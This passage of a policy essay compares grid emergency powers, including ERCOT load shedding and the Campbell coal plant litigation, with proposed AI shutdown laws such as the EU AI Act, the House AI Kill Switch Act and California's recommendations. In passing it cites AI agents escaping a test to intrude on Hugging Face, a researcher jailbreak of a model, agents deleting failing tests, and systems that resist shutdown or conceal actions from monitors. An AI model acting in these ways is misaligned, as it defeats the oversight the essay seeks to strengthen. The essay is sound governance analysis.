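Several investigative powers come before this one in the Act. The Commission can demand documents from the company. If those are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model through its API or other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the whole Union, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by issuing an alert.

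Article 93 allows the Commission to act where "necessary and appropriate". To make a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission's evaluation must also have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for withdrawal or recall, even though these are harsher measures. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for them, because EU law requires official action to be proportionate.

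The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with the company and, if the company offers adequate commitments, make them binding. The talks between Anthropic and Commerce in June followed a similar course, but no legal procedure for them had been published beforehand.

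These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the American directive. Companies whose models were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's obligations for general-purpose models.

The power covers only the Union's market, so a developer could comply by refusing European customers while running the same model elsewhere. That is adequate for an unsafe product, but it would do little about an AI system attacking European computers from a data centre on another continent. The procedure also suits a danger that develops over weeks. In grid law, it probably most resembles the Australian procedure for keeping an old power station open, which includes a draft order and a comment period. It is much less like a control-room call to cut load.

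### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote their bill partly in response to the June directive. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" because it had nothing better. The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced on 23 July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives).

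The bill has two size tests, one for the AI system and one for the company. An AI system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must operate the system or a product containing it, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

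These tests would catch the largest American developers and probably the biggest cloud companies that resell their models. They would miss a good deal else:

- A developer that publishes its weights and runs no service of its own seems to fall outside the second test, although the phrase "other similar mechanism" leaves some room for argument.
- The mid-sized firm imagined by Colgan and colleagues, which adapts a licensed model for cyber operations, would almost certainly earn too little.
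- A model that a developer uses only internally is not on offer to anyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach at Hugging Face, disclosed two days before the bill appeared, involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The revenue test in the U.S. House of Representatives text counts revenue from "such technology" in the preceding year. If that means one particular model, every new model would be exempt at first, because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 was three days old when Commerce acted and would not have been covered. If the phrase means all of a company's large AI systems taken together, Anthropic could have been covered from the day it released the model. The second reading fits the sponsors' purpose much better. The Homeland Security Secretary could settle the question, because the bill requires the Secretary to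 update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

The Secretary would exercise the powers through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and infrastructure. Under the first power, the Secretary would have to make rules within 90 days requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. In making the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated set of milder measures. Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

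The Secretary must first determine, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. The Secretary may then use the emergency power to order the company to take action proportionate to the incident, including any of those four steps. The bill is better suited to stopping systems than section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, because every action the bill names is a way of stopping something, while the orders permitted by section 202(c) are almost entirely about running equipment.

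A company could pay fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would be crushing for a company near the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, but the biggest developers might be able to bear it. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in over $20 million a day, so it would lose less by paying the maximum fine than by giving up that revenue.

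Fines would also come late, since the Secretary can impose them only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A court order would probably be a stronger threat, and the bill lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to seek one, even before a violation happens.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the short session after the midterm elections. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would then be in a better position, because Democrats will control the House and elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November.

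### Proposals in California and the United Kingdom

California's proposal goes further than the House bill in some respects. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned advice on strengthening the state's AI laws. His order, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), mentions AI agents working to defeat security protocols and people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products. It also says that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. Because so many are there, a state order that reached a developer's headquarters could stop a service used around the world.

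California's Government Operations Agency published its AI recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage, from training to deployment. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

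The word "verified" means that California's version would have somebody establish beforehand that the shutdown procedure works, much as Texas requires utilities to have curtailment equipment in place before a large customer connects. The House bill would instead require a company to maintain the ability to stop its system, and would have CISA check afterwards that the company had carried out an order. Newsom had already signed two California laws that could help provide people to do the checking, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and another creating a register of AI auditors.

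The recommendations still need to become law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Congress could also limit them. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since described a version that would keep more protective state laws, but had not released the text. The original wording does not mention shutdown powers, so a state shutdown power might survive, but the state would lose much of the information it needs to use that power well.

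A proposed amendment in the United Kingdom covers data centres as well as AI systems. Including data centres could close a gap in the American bill, because a data centre's owner can disconnect a machine no matter who trained the model running on it or how little revenue it earns. An order could then reach the cyber firm that rents racks. But data centre owners generally do not know what their customers' chips are computing, so the order would have to identify the right machines to avoid disconnecting every other customer in the building.

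### Why developers cannot simply agree to pause

An order to slow down may still be needed even if the heads of the leading companies favour slowing down, as four of them said they did in September 2026. Each company is free to slow its own work, but an agreement to slow down together would run into American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce.

A good motive is not much of a defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court refused to weigh that argument, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and an industry could not decide otherwise for itself. An agreement to pause AI development for safety would have to overcome the same objection.

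On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The case looks weak if the subscribers' only evidence is public statements, because they must prove an agreement and several executives may reach the same opinion independently. But a real pause would require private conversations about who stops first, what counts as stopping and how anyone would check, and the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of them.

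Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because a waiver broad enough to cover a pause would also let the four richest companies in the field decide together how fast everyone's products improve.

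Electricity grids avoid this problem. Competing power plants often cut their output at the same moment without being accused of running a cartel, because each is following the system operator's instructions under rules a regulator has approved. If the owners agreed on the same cuts among themselves, they could face an antitrust investigation. By the same logic, a public order to slow several AI developers at once would need no antitrust waiver, provided the law authorised the order. This is a reason to have an outside authority even if every developer wants to slow down.

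The House bill would not fully provide that authority, because its emergency orders apply only to "the covered entity at issue", meaning the company whose system was involved in an incident. The Secretary could stop one developer's model but could not order its competitors to slow down at the same time, so the stopped company would lose customers to them.

### No control room and no point of connection

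Grid operators have engineers who monitor the system around the clock, using measurements that do not rely on owners to report truthfully. No government has anything similar for AI. The Commerce Department acted in June on a report from researchers at another company, and officials and Anthropic then spent more than two weeks reviewing the evidence. Under the House bill, CISA could learn of an incident from the company's own report, up to 15 days after the company did.

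The United States does have some of the necessary staff. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. However, the House bill gives the decision to Homeland Security and requires it only to consult the Commerce Secretary, so the people who test a model would work in a different department from those who decide whether to stop it. Europe's arrangement is better in this respect because the Commission evaluates models and can also order their withdrawal. Even so, periodic testing is more like inspecting a power station than operating a grid.

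A government control room for AI may be unrealistic, because working out whether an AI agent is misbehaving can mean reading through what it has done, and those records belong to the developer and its customers. A more modest body could still do part of the job without continuously reading users' conversations. It would need technical staff on call at all hours, a tested line to each developer's operations team and enough prior knowledge of each model to judge a report within hours.

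The other missing element is a moment like a grid connection, when the company still needs something from the authorities. The EU comes closest, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met, or will meet, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this threshold once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission hears about the largest models early, sometimes before training is finished. But the developer does not need the Commission's permission to release them, whereas a Texas utility can refuse to switch on the supply until the breaker is in place.

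The House bill's duties apply much later, only after a company has earned half a billion dollars from its system in a year. By then, customers may have built the model into hospitals and banks, and licensed copies may be running on machines the developer does not control. A law could intervene earlier by requiring a working means of shutdown as a condition of buying or leasing chips. A company must secure an enormous number of chips before it can spend $100 million on computing, the bill's other threshold, and it usually does so months before the model has any users.

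## What counts as an emergency

Every emergency power has a trigger, the condition that must hold before anyone may use it. Some grid triggers are measurements that operators read off instruments, such as a fall in frequency or in spare generating capacity. Others are declarations, which take effect because an official has decided that an emergency exists. When ERCOT cut off customers in February 2021, people argued bitterly about who had caused the shortage, but nobody seriously disputed that there was one. When the US Energy Secretary declared an emergency to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant open, people disputed whether there was an emergency at all, and the dispute was before a federal court for well over a year.

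### Reserves, frequency and the three alert levels

A falling frequency shows that demand already exceeds supply. Low operating reserves give earlier warning. These reserves are the plants, batteries and interruptible customers that can close a gap within seconds or minutes, and an operator tries to hold enough of them to cover the sudden loss of a large power station without customers noticing. When almost no reserves are left, the frequency can still be perfectly steady even though one more breakdown would lead to load shedding.

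NERC's emergency standard sorts shortages into three levels of energy emergency alert. A reliability coordinator declares the level, on its own initiative or at the request of the body that balances supply and demand in the area. NERC defines the levels in words, and ERCOT adds megawatt thresholds for Texas.

| Level | NERC's definition | ERCOT's reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All available generation is in use, and the operator is concerned about keeping its required reserves | Below 2,500 MW |
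| 2 | The operator can no longer meet its expected energy needs and is using its emergency plans, but still has its minimum reserves | Below 2,000 MW |
| 3 | The operator cannot keep its minimum reserves, and cutting firm load is imminent or under way | Below 1,500 MW |

For levels 1 and 2, ERCOT must also expect that reserves will not recover within 30 minutes. Low frequency alone can justify the higher levels. ERCOT has raised all three thresholds since the 2021 storm, when they were 2,300, 1,750 and 1,000 megawatts. On the night of the near-collapse, it declared level 1 at 12:15 a.m., level 2 at 1:07 and level 3 at 1:20, so it had 65 minutes between the first alert and the first order to cut customers off. A higher threshold gives operators more time but also produces more alerts that are not followed by a serious shortage.

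These triggers still involve some judgment. Someone has to forecast the next 30 minutes, and NERC's level 1 depends partly on whether the operator is "concerned". But the room for judgment is small, because anyone can look up afterwards what the reserves were and see within half an hour whether the forecast was right.

### The orders to keep J.H. Campbell open

Section 202(c) sets no numerical threshold for an emergency. The Energy Secretary may act after determining that one exists, and until 2025 secretaries mostly used this power for storms, heatwaves and similar short crises.

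Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close the 1,560-megawatt Campbell plant on 31 May 2025. Eight days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the company and the regional grid operator, MISO, to keep it open until at least 21 August, the Washington Examiner reported. No blackout or storm prompted the order. According to Utility Dive, the department relied on NERC's assessment of the coming summer, which found MISO at elevated risk of a shortage if demand reached a stressed peak. It also relied on MISO's report on its capacity auction, in which power plants commit to being available. Wright quoted that report as showing "sufficient capacity" but a tighter balance in summer.

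This was weak evidence for an emergency. NERC's assessment placed no region at high risk, and it listed Texas, New England and the Southwest Power Pool at the same elevated risk as MISO. If elevated risk were enough, the Secretary could have declared an emergency across a large part of the country that summer.

The Department of Energy issued a second order on 20 August 2025, finding an emergency in parts of the Midwest due to shortages of electricity and of generating plants "and other causes". It defended that finding in its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). It issued further orders about every 90 days. Michigan challenged the third on the grounds that it relied on an outdated reliability assessment, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Motion to Halt DOE’s Third Order Forcing Continued Operation* (2025). By the sixth order,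 in August 2026, Michigan had asked the department to reconsider five times and had gone to court four times, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel to Challenge 6th Unlawful DOE Order Forcing Operation* (2026).

Campbell was one of several plants under such orders. Kelly, Jagetia and Hauser (2026), in *The health harms of keeping fossil fuel plants from retiring*, count six coal plants and one gas plant. They point out that many of these plants ran only a fraction of the time, and that one Indiana unit, Schahfer 18, had produced nothing by the end of June 2026. They work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which was suing over the Campbell order. Low running time is weaker evidence against the orders than they suggest, because a plant can be useful as a reserve without running. That explanation is less convincing for a unit that produces nothing for months.

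### Who decides what the word means

The two sides disagreed about the facts and, more deeply, about who decides what counts as an emergency. The department told the court that the Federal Power Act gives the Secretary broad emergency authority to prevent plants from closing (Goldberg, 2026, *Coal Plant Order Was Right Call, Energy Dept. Tells DC Circ*). Inside Climate News put the position more bluntly in a headline, saying the administration "alone decides" what an energy emergency is. As a fallback, the department's lawyer told the judges in May 2026 that "substantial evidence" supported the order, Utility Dive reported.

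Michigan, two other states and a group of environmental organisations replied that Congress had meant the power only for imminent emergencies. But if the Secretary may act only when a blackout is imminent, it may be too late to do much. The legal blog Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* captured this difficulty in the title of its account of the hearing, "Waiting for Blackouts". According to Rives (2026), the judges pressed both sides to say where they would draw the line.

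On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit struck down the first order 3–0 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Pillard's opinion interprets the word "emergency" in three steps.

The judges began with the Act's list of possible causes and concluded that the power covers an identified risk of a substantial shortfall that calls for immediate action.

The court then looked at the neighbouring provisions. Section 202(a) helps utilities coordinate voluntarily, and section 202(b) lets FERC order a company to connect to others and sell them power if a state or utility asks. Section 202(c), which needs no such request, comes after both, so the court inferred that Congress meant it as the last of the three options.

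Past practice supported the same conclusion. States have regulated power plants for almost a century and decide which ones to build and close. Michigan's regulator and MISO had approved the plan to close Campbell after finding that new sources would more than replace its output. Earlier administrations had used section 202(c) for short crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather, and had left long-term planning to the states.

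The court held that the Secretary needs a risk of substantial harm that "calls for immediate action by DOE in particular". The department had shown only "the mere possibility" of a shortfall, without saying how severe it might be, when or where it might happen, or how likely it was, according to the summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. The court also warned that the department's looser reading "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market, as quoted in Howland (2026), *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

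The ruling leaves the Secretary more room than it may seem to. The harm does not have to have started. The court's test is how urgently someone must act, which can differ from how soon the harm will arrive. A shortage forecast for next winter might qualify if the only way to prevent it takes nine months and the states refuse to act, although the court's examples are all short crises. The Secretary also still makes the finding of fact, but the court rejected the department's claim that a Secretary who makes the finding can also broaden the meaning of "emergency" to fit it.

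### After the ruling

The order that the court struck down had expired more than a year earlier, and the plant was by then running under a sixth order. On 26 October the department asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the court had wrongly required the Secretary to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request. They thought the ruling limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The department issued a seventh order on 13 November, while the request was pending (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

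The court refused to reconsider, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Federal Court Denies DOE Rehearing on Campbell Coal Plant Order* (2026), published on 7 December. The refusal also affects other plants, because it leaves in place a reading of the Act that all of the Department of Energy's orders stopping retirements must satisfy (Howland makes a similar point in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*, 2026). The seventh order will be lawful only if the department can now describe a specific and urgent danger, which it failed to do for the first.

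Klass and Owen (2026) see the orders as part of a larger shift. In *The President and the Power Grid*, they argue that the president has used powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies against planned closures, and has weakened FERC, the expert regulator. A vague trigger makes such a shift easy, because an official who dislikes the outcome of ordinary planning can call it an emergency.

### The four kinds of covered incident

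The AI Kill Switch Act also relies on a declaration, but it defines what qualifies. The Homeland Security Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House text lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

**Interference with a shutdown** covers "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a covered AI system. The interference can come from a hacker, a disgruntled engineer or the AI system itself, and nobody has to be harmed. The bill does not specify whose instructions count. A developer's surely do, but a customer who tells an agent to stop halfway through a task is also giving a lawful instruction, and the bill defines an AI system broadly enough that a single agent might be one. On that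 reading, an agent that finishes its task after the customer presses "stop" has caused a covered incident.

**Deaths or large losses.** An incident also occurs when a system's conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, provided the conduct was "unintended by a developer or operator". This is the only part of the definition with numerical thresholds, and they can be hard to apply. Adding up the losses from a cyberattack can take weeks. And if a chatbot contributes to ten suicides in ten cities over a year, the bill leaves it unclear whether that is one occurrence or ten that each fall below the threshold.

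**Concealment.** A system that hides "a capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism meets the definition, even if it causes no damage. This is a sensible concern, since every other safeguard depends on the monitors working. But the clause also covers some trivial cases, since a coding agent that leaves a failed command out of its log has arguably concealed an action. The most serious cases would be the hardest to prove, because nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably enough to show that it hid one.

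**Loss of control.** The bill defines this as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples:

- disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context"
- changing safety restrictions without permission
- subverting a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
- getting unauthorised access to its own weights

These examples are alarming, but the word "including" comes before them, so they illustrate the definition without limiting it. An agent told to fix a program sometimes deletes the tests that the program fails. Its developer did not intend that goal, so a literal reader could call the deletion a loss of control.

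This last category is so broad that it weakens the carefully set damage threshold. If a system pursued its own ends and caused $5 million in losses, far below the $100 million threshold, the Secretary could still act by calling it a loss of control. The threshold really matters only for accidents in which a system pursues the right goal badly, such as a medical model that miscalculates doses.

The Campbell ruling gives some idea of how a court would handle this. The bill has the Secretary "determine" that an incident has occurred, much as section 202(c) has the Energy Secretary determine that an emergency exists. A court would probably accept a reasonable finding about what an AI system did, but decide for itself what "concealment" or "loss of control" means. It might well read the definition narrowly to keep the Secretary from intervening routinely, but developers would not know how it would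 be read until somebody sued.

### Testing the definition on two events from 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to fit into the definition because it began as an internal test, even though it looks like the sort of event such a bill is meant for.

The better reading is that the exclusion covers only what happens inside the controlled environment. Congress would have little reason to protect a test that was damaging somebody else's computers, and the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor expressly ties to a controlled environment. OpenAI could therefore argue that everything the agents did was part of structured testing, since the test was still running.

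Even if the exclusion does not apply, the damage category would require $100 million in losses. Loss of control fits better, particularly if the agents changed or bypassed restrictions without permission. But if they broke out to complete the task OpenAI had set them, the company could say that it intended the goal and was surprised only by the method. The bill refers to unintended goals, but AI agents that misbehave are often pursuing the assigned goal by unacceptable means. The examples probably cover such cases, since an agent can alter a safety restriction in pursuit of any goal, but adding the words "or means" would cover them more securely.

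Even then, the company might not count as a covered entity for the model, because it was unreleased. The gap is understandable because the bill's text is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

The Fable 5 jailbreak, in which Amazon's researchers got the model to write an exploit, fits the bill's definition less well. No one interfered with a shutdown, and no one died or lost $100 million. The model did not hide anything from a monitor, because the researchers did the evading. Their work may also have been red-teaming, which the bill excludes.

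The loss-of-control category fits jailbreaks poorly, because in a jailbreak the system does what a person wants and the danger comes from that person. An official determined to act could still invoke it by arguing that Fable 5 pursues a goal Anthropic did not intend when it writes exploits for a user. But that argument would make every successful jailbreak a loss of control.

Misuse falls within the damage category once it has caused harm, at least if "unintended by a developer or operator" requires only that the developer did not intend the harm. The bill also requires companies to be able to suspend an account or a pattern of use that the Secretary identifies as risking a violation of law, but the Secretary has express power to order a suspension only after a covered incident has occurred. The sponsors wrote the bill partly in response to the June directive, but it would probably not have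 authorised that directive.

### "Has occurred" and "credible risk"

The bill contains a second, earlier trigger. When making rules about companies' technical capabilities, the Secretary must consider a graduated framework that applies when there is "evidence of a credible risk of a covered ...". The emergency power requires that an incident "has occurred".

The two are not connected. The Secretary must consider the framework but need not adopt it, and the framework concerns what companies must be able to do. The bill does not expressly authorize anyone to order a company to throttle a system because of a credible risk. Perhaps the Secretary could write a rule requiring companies to apply the measures themselves when the evidence appears, but a company could reasonably object that Congress put the power to issue orders elsewhere and attached a stricter condition to it.

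This arrangement would seem strange to a grid operator, because Level 1 exists so that operators can act while everyone still has power. If ERCOT had needed to find that a blackout had occurred before acting, it would have had no authority at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021, and the grid might have collapsed before it gained that authority.

The comparison is a little unfair to the bill, because its incidents, apart from the deaths and losses, are warning signs. A system that resists a shutdown or deceives its monitors may not have hurt anyone yet, so an order can still come before the damage. As the court now reads section 202(c), the Energy Secretary may act on a future danger but has to show that it is substantial and specific. Under the bill, the Homeland Security Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, though in most cases a small one would be enough.

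The bill does not cover a danger known before any incident. If testers found that a widely used model would help almost anyone make a pathogen, the Secretary could not order the model off the market until someone had used it that way, because nothing would have happened outside testing.

### What could play the part of reserves

A measured trigger for AI emergencies needs something to measure, and the candidate here is inferred from how grid reserves work. Reserves are useful because they show whether the grid could absorb the next failure, even when nothing has failed yet. The equivalent for AI would be a measure of a company's ability to catch and stop a misbehaving system, which would not require measuring how dangerous the system is.

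One way to write this down is as a margin of time:

margin = T − (D + S)

Here T is how long a misbehaving system would need to do serious and irreversible harm, D is how long the company takes to notice, and S is how long it takes to stop the system after that. Suppose T is 60 minutes, monitors review each agent's actions within 20 minutes, and stopping an agent takes 10. The margin, T − D − S, is 30 minutes. If the agents' workload then grows faster than the monitoring and reviews fall 55 minutes behind, the margin drops to minus five minutes. No agent has misbehaved, but the company has run out of reserves, and a regulator could require it to slow its agents until the reviews catch up.

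An inspector could test D and S by planting a harmless fake violation and timing the response. T is the weak part of the formula because it is an estimate that depends on the model's abilities and what the model can reach. For some harms, such as a single answer containing a dangerous recipe, T is close to zero and the formula doesn't help.

The more obvious signals of an emergency are easier to measure but less informative. A cloud company can check computing power from chip counts and electricity bills without trusting the developer. But the same chips, drawing the same power, can be used to help with homework or to break into a bank. Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are more relevant, but they change only when the model or its tools change. Like the rating on a power station's nameplate, they indicate what a system can do rather than what it is doing now. The EU's threshold of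 10^25 training operations is also based on a fixed quantity.

A regulator could count blocked requests in real time, but the count would probably be misleading. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 flags more harmless coding requests than its predecessor, so the count would have risen when Anthropic switched the filter on, even without any increase in misuse.

Verification is harder still. Power plants report their own availability, but a meter at the grid connection measures what they deliver. An AI developer keeps the logs, runs the monitors and decides what they should treat as a violation. If a bad reading could lead to a shutdown, the developer would have a reason to look less carefully. Someone else should therefore run the tests, plausibly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the independent assessors that California is setting up.

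Outsiders would still see little of the results under the House bill, which exempts from freedom of information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of weak monitors would help attackers. ERCOT, however, shows its reserves on a public web page, so anyone can check them when it declares an emergency.

### Acting early on a specific danger

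The best argument for an early trigger is that some losses are permanent. The Energy Department had a version of this argument in the Campbell case, though it had little evidence. Once a company dismantles a coal plant, no emergency order can bring it back, so an official who waits until a shortage is imminent may act too late. The argument is stronger for AI because a government can stop a hosted model for a week and then restore it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded or that a system has copied to machines abroad.

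Disaster is always possible with AI, so possibility alone is useless as a trigger for emergency powers. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half wanted a pause in development. A Secretary who needed only a credible fear to declare an emergency could declare one at any time, and would often be under pressure to. Developers would respond by reporting less, which would be especially damaging under a bill that relies on their reports.

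The gaps the court found in the Campbell order make a good checklist for an AI declaration. An official would have to state what harm is expected, how severe and how probable it is, which system would cause it, and how soon. The requirement that federal action be a last resort also carries over, with the developer in place of the states. The official should explain why the company cannot or will not deal with the danger itself.

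The June directive would have done badly on this test because the letter did not explain the specific concern. Officials may have had a better answer on the last point if David Sacks was right that Anthropic had refused to act.

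## Which measures come first and who is cut first

Even in an emergency, grid operators try nearly everything else before they cut off ordinary customers. They start with extra power and cuts in consumption that companies have offered to sell, and they leave households until late. They can follow a standard order because a megawatt that a steelworks stops using relieves a shortage as much as a megawatt from another power plant. Operators can therefore begin with whichever measure burdens people least.

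### The sequence in Texas

ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026) set out the order of measures for Texas. ERCOT must first use the market as fully as it can without endangering the grid. If market offers do not supply enough power, it orders particular plants to run at their maximum, starts others that can be ready in time, and draws on its reserves. It may also tell utilities to lower the voltage on local lines slightly, so that many appliances draw less power but stay on.

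If reserves fall below 3,000 megawatts and ERCOT does not expect them to recover within half an hour, it may next call on customers with paid contracts that oblige them to cut their use within 10 or 30 minutes.

The later steps follow the alert levels. At level 1, ERCOT imports what it can from neighbouring grids, keeps running plants that were due to shut down and has batteries stop charging. At level 2, it calls on more of the customers who are paid to cut their use, and they have ten minutes to respond. ERCOT must develop a way to choose among them by random sampling, presumably so that the same factories are not always cut first, though it may also call on all of them at once. It appeals to the public through the news media to save electricity, if it has not already done so. It can also have some customers moved onto a neighbouring grid, which eases the shortage without cutting off their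 power.

At level 3, ERCOT orders utilities to shed firm load in blocks of 100 megawatts. If the shortage lasts, the utilities try to rotate the outages, restoring some circuits and switching off others.

ERCOT may skip straight to level 3 when frequency settles below 59.8 Hz, and it must do so below 59.5 Hz.

The guide also lets large customers volunteer to be the first to reduce demand when reserves drop below 3,100 megawatts. These rules were not yet in operation in August 2026. If one of these customers failed to reduce its demand, ERCOT could have the utility disconnect that customer remotely. A utility would exclude these customers when calculating its share of a forced cut, which would give it a reason to recruit them.

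### Relays that cut customers automatically

When frequency falls fast, there is no time for these measures. Utilities therefore install relays that measure frequency and automatically open a circuit breaker when it drops below a set level, without a decision from the control room. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the federal inquiry into that month's winter storm, relays in Texas disconnect some customers who are paid to be cut off at 59.7 Hz and the first block of ordinary customers at 59.3 Hz. They disconnect more blocks at lower frequencies, and together the relays must cover at least 25 per cent of demand.

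A relay cannot detect why the frequency is falling or who is on the circuit, so the utility has to consider both when deciding where to install one. The relays may also disconnect too few customers. When a separation from the rest of the grid is followed by automatic shedding, ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038* (2026) tells operators to order further cuts by hand.

The paid measures and the automatic ones draw partly on the same customers. In 2021, paid customers on relays could supply up to 60 per cent of the 2,300 megawatts of fast reserves that ERCOT required. At 1:11 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT ordered some of them off early. Demand fell by 423 megawatts and frequency returned to its normal range within five minutes, but the reserve from such customers had dropped from 907 to 391 megawatts. ERCOT had avoided cutting off households for the moment, but it had less automatic protection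 when another power plant failed two minutes later.

### Sharing out a shortage of 1,000 megawatts

Suppose a grid is 1,000 megawatts short after the operator has called on every available plant. Interruptible customers give up 400 megawatts, and a public appeal saves another 150. That leaves 450 megawatts of firm load to shed. Three utilities serve 50, 30 and 20 per cent of demand, and the operator divides the cut in the same proportions.

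| Source of the reduction | Calculation | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptible customers | | 400 |
| Voluntary savings | | 150 |
| Utility A | 50% of 450 | 225 |
| Utility B | 30% of 450 | 135 |
| Utility C | 20% of 450 | 90 |
| Total | | 1,000 |

The voluntary savings are the least certain figure, because the operator cannot know how many people will respond to an appeal. If people save only 50 megawatts, the utilities have to shed 550, and their shares rise to 275, 165 and 110 megawatts.

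Texas divides forced cuts in much the same way. The *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding* section of the Texas Utilities Code requires the state's utility commission to base the shares on past peak demand in each season. ERCOT publishes separate tables for summer and winter, so a utility whose customers heat with electricity should take a larger share in a cold snap than in a heatwave.

Even when every utility sheds the same percentage of its demand, the cuts can fall more heavily on some utilities' customers than on others', because utilities differ in how much of their demand is protected. Suppose total demand in the example is 9,000 megawatts, so that each utility sheds 5 per cent of its own. A quarter of Utility A's demand is on circuits that serve hospitals and other protected customers. It can spread its 225-megawatt cut over the other 3,375 megawatts, leaving about 7 per cent of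 that demand without power at any moment. Utility C serves a city centre where protected circuits carry 60 per cent of demand. Its 90-megawatt cut falls on the remaining 720 megawatts, so 12.5 per cent of that demand is without power.

### Winter Storm Uri and the gas facilities

The milder measures ran out quickly in Winter Storm Uri, which brought the Texas grid close to collapse in February 2021. ERCOT called on 847 megawatts of paid emergency reductions at 12:15 a.m. on 15 February, another 52 at 1:07 and another 423 at 1:11. At 1:20 it ordered the first forced cuts, 1,000 megawatts of firm load. These cuts grew to 10,500 megawatts by 2 a.m. and 20,000 by 7 p.m. The paid reductions came to about 1,320 megawatts, less than 7 per cent of the forced cuts at their peak.

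The grid's frequency fell as low as 59.302 Hz that night, 0.002 Hz above the level at which relays would have started cutting off ordinary customers.

ERCOT kept shedding load for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, and FERC and NERC link most of the deaths to the outages. The causes included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

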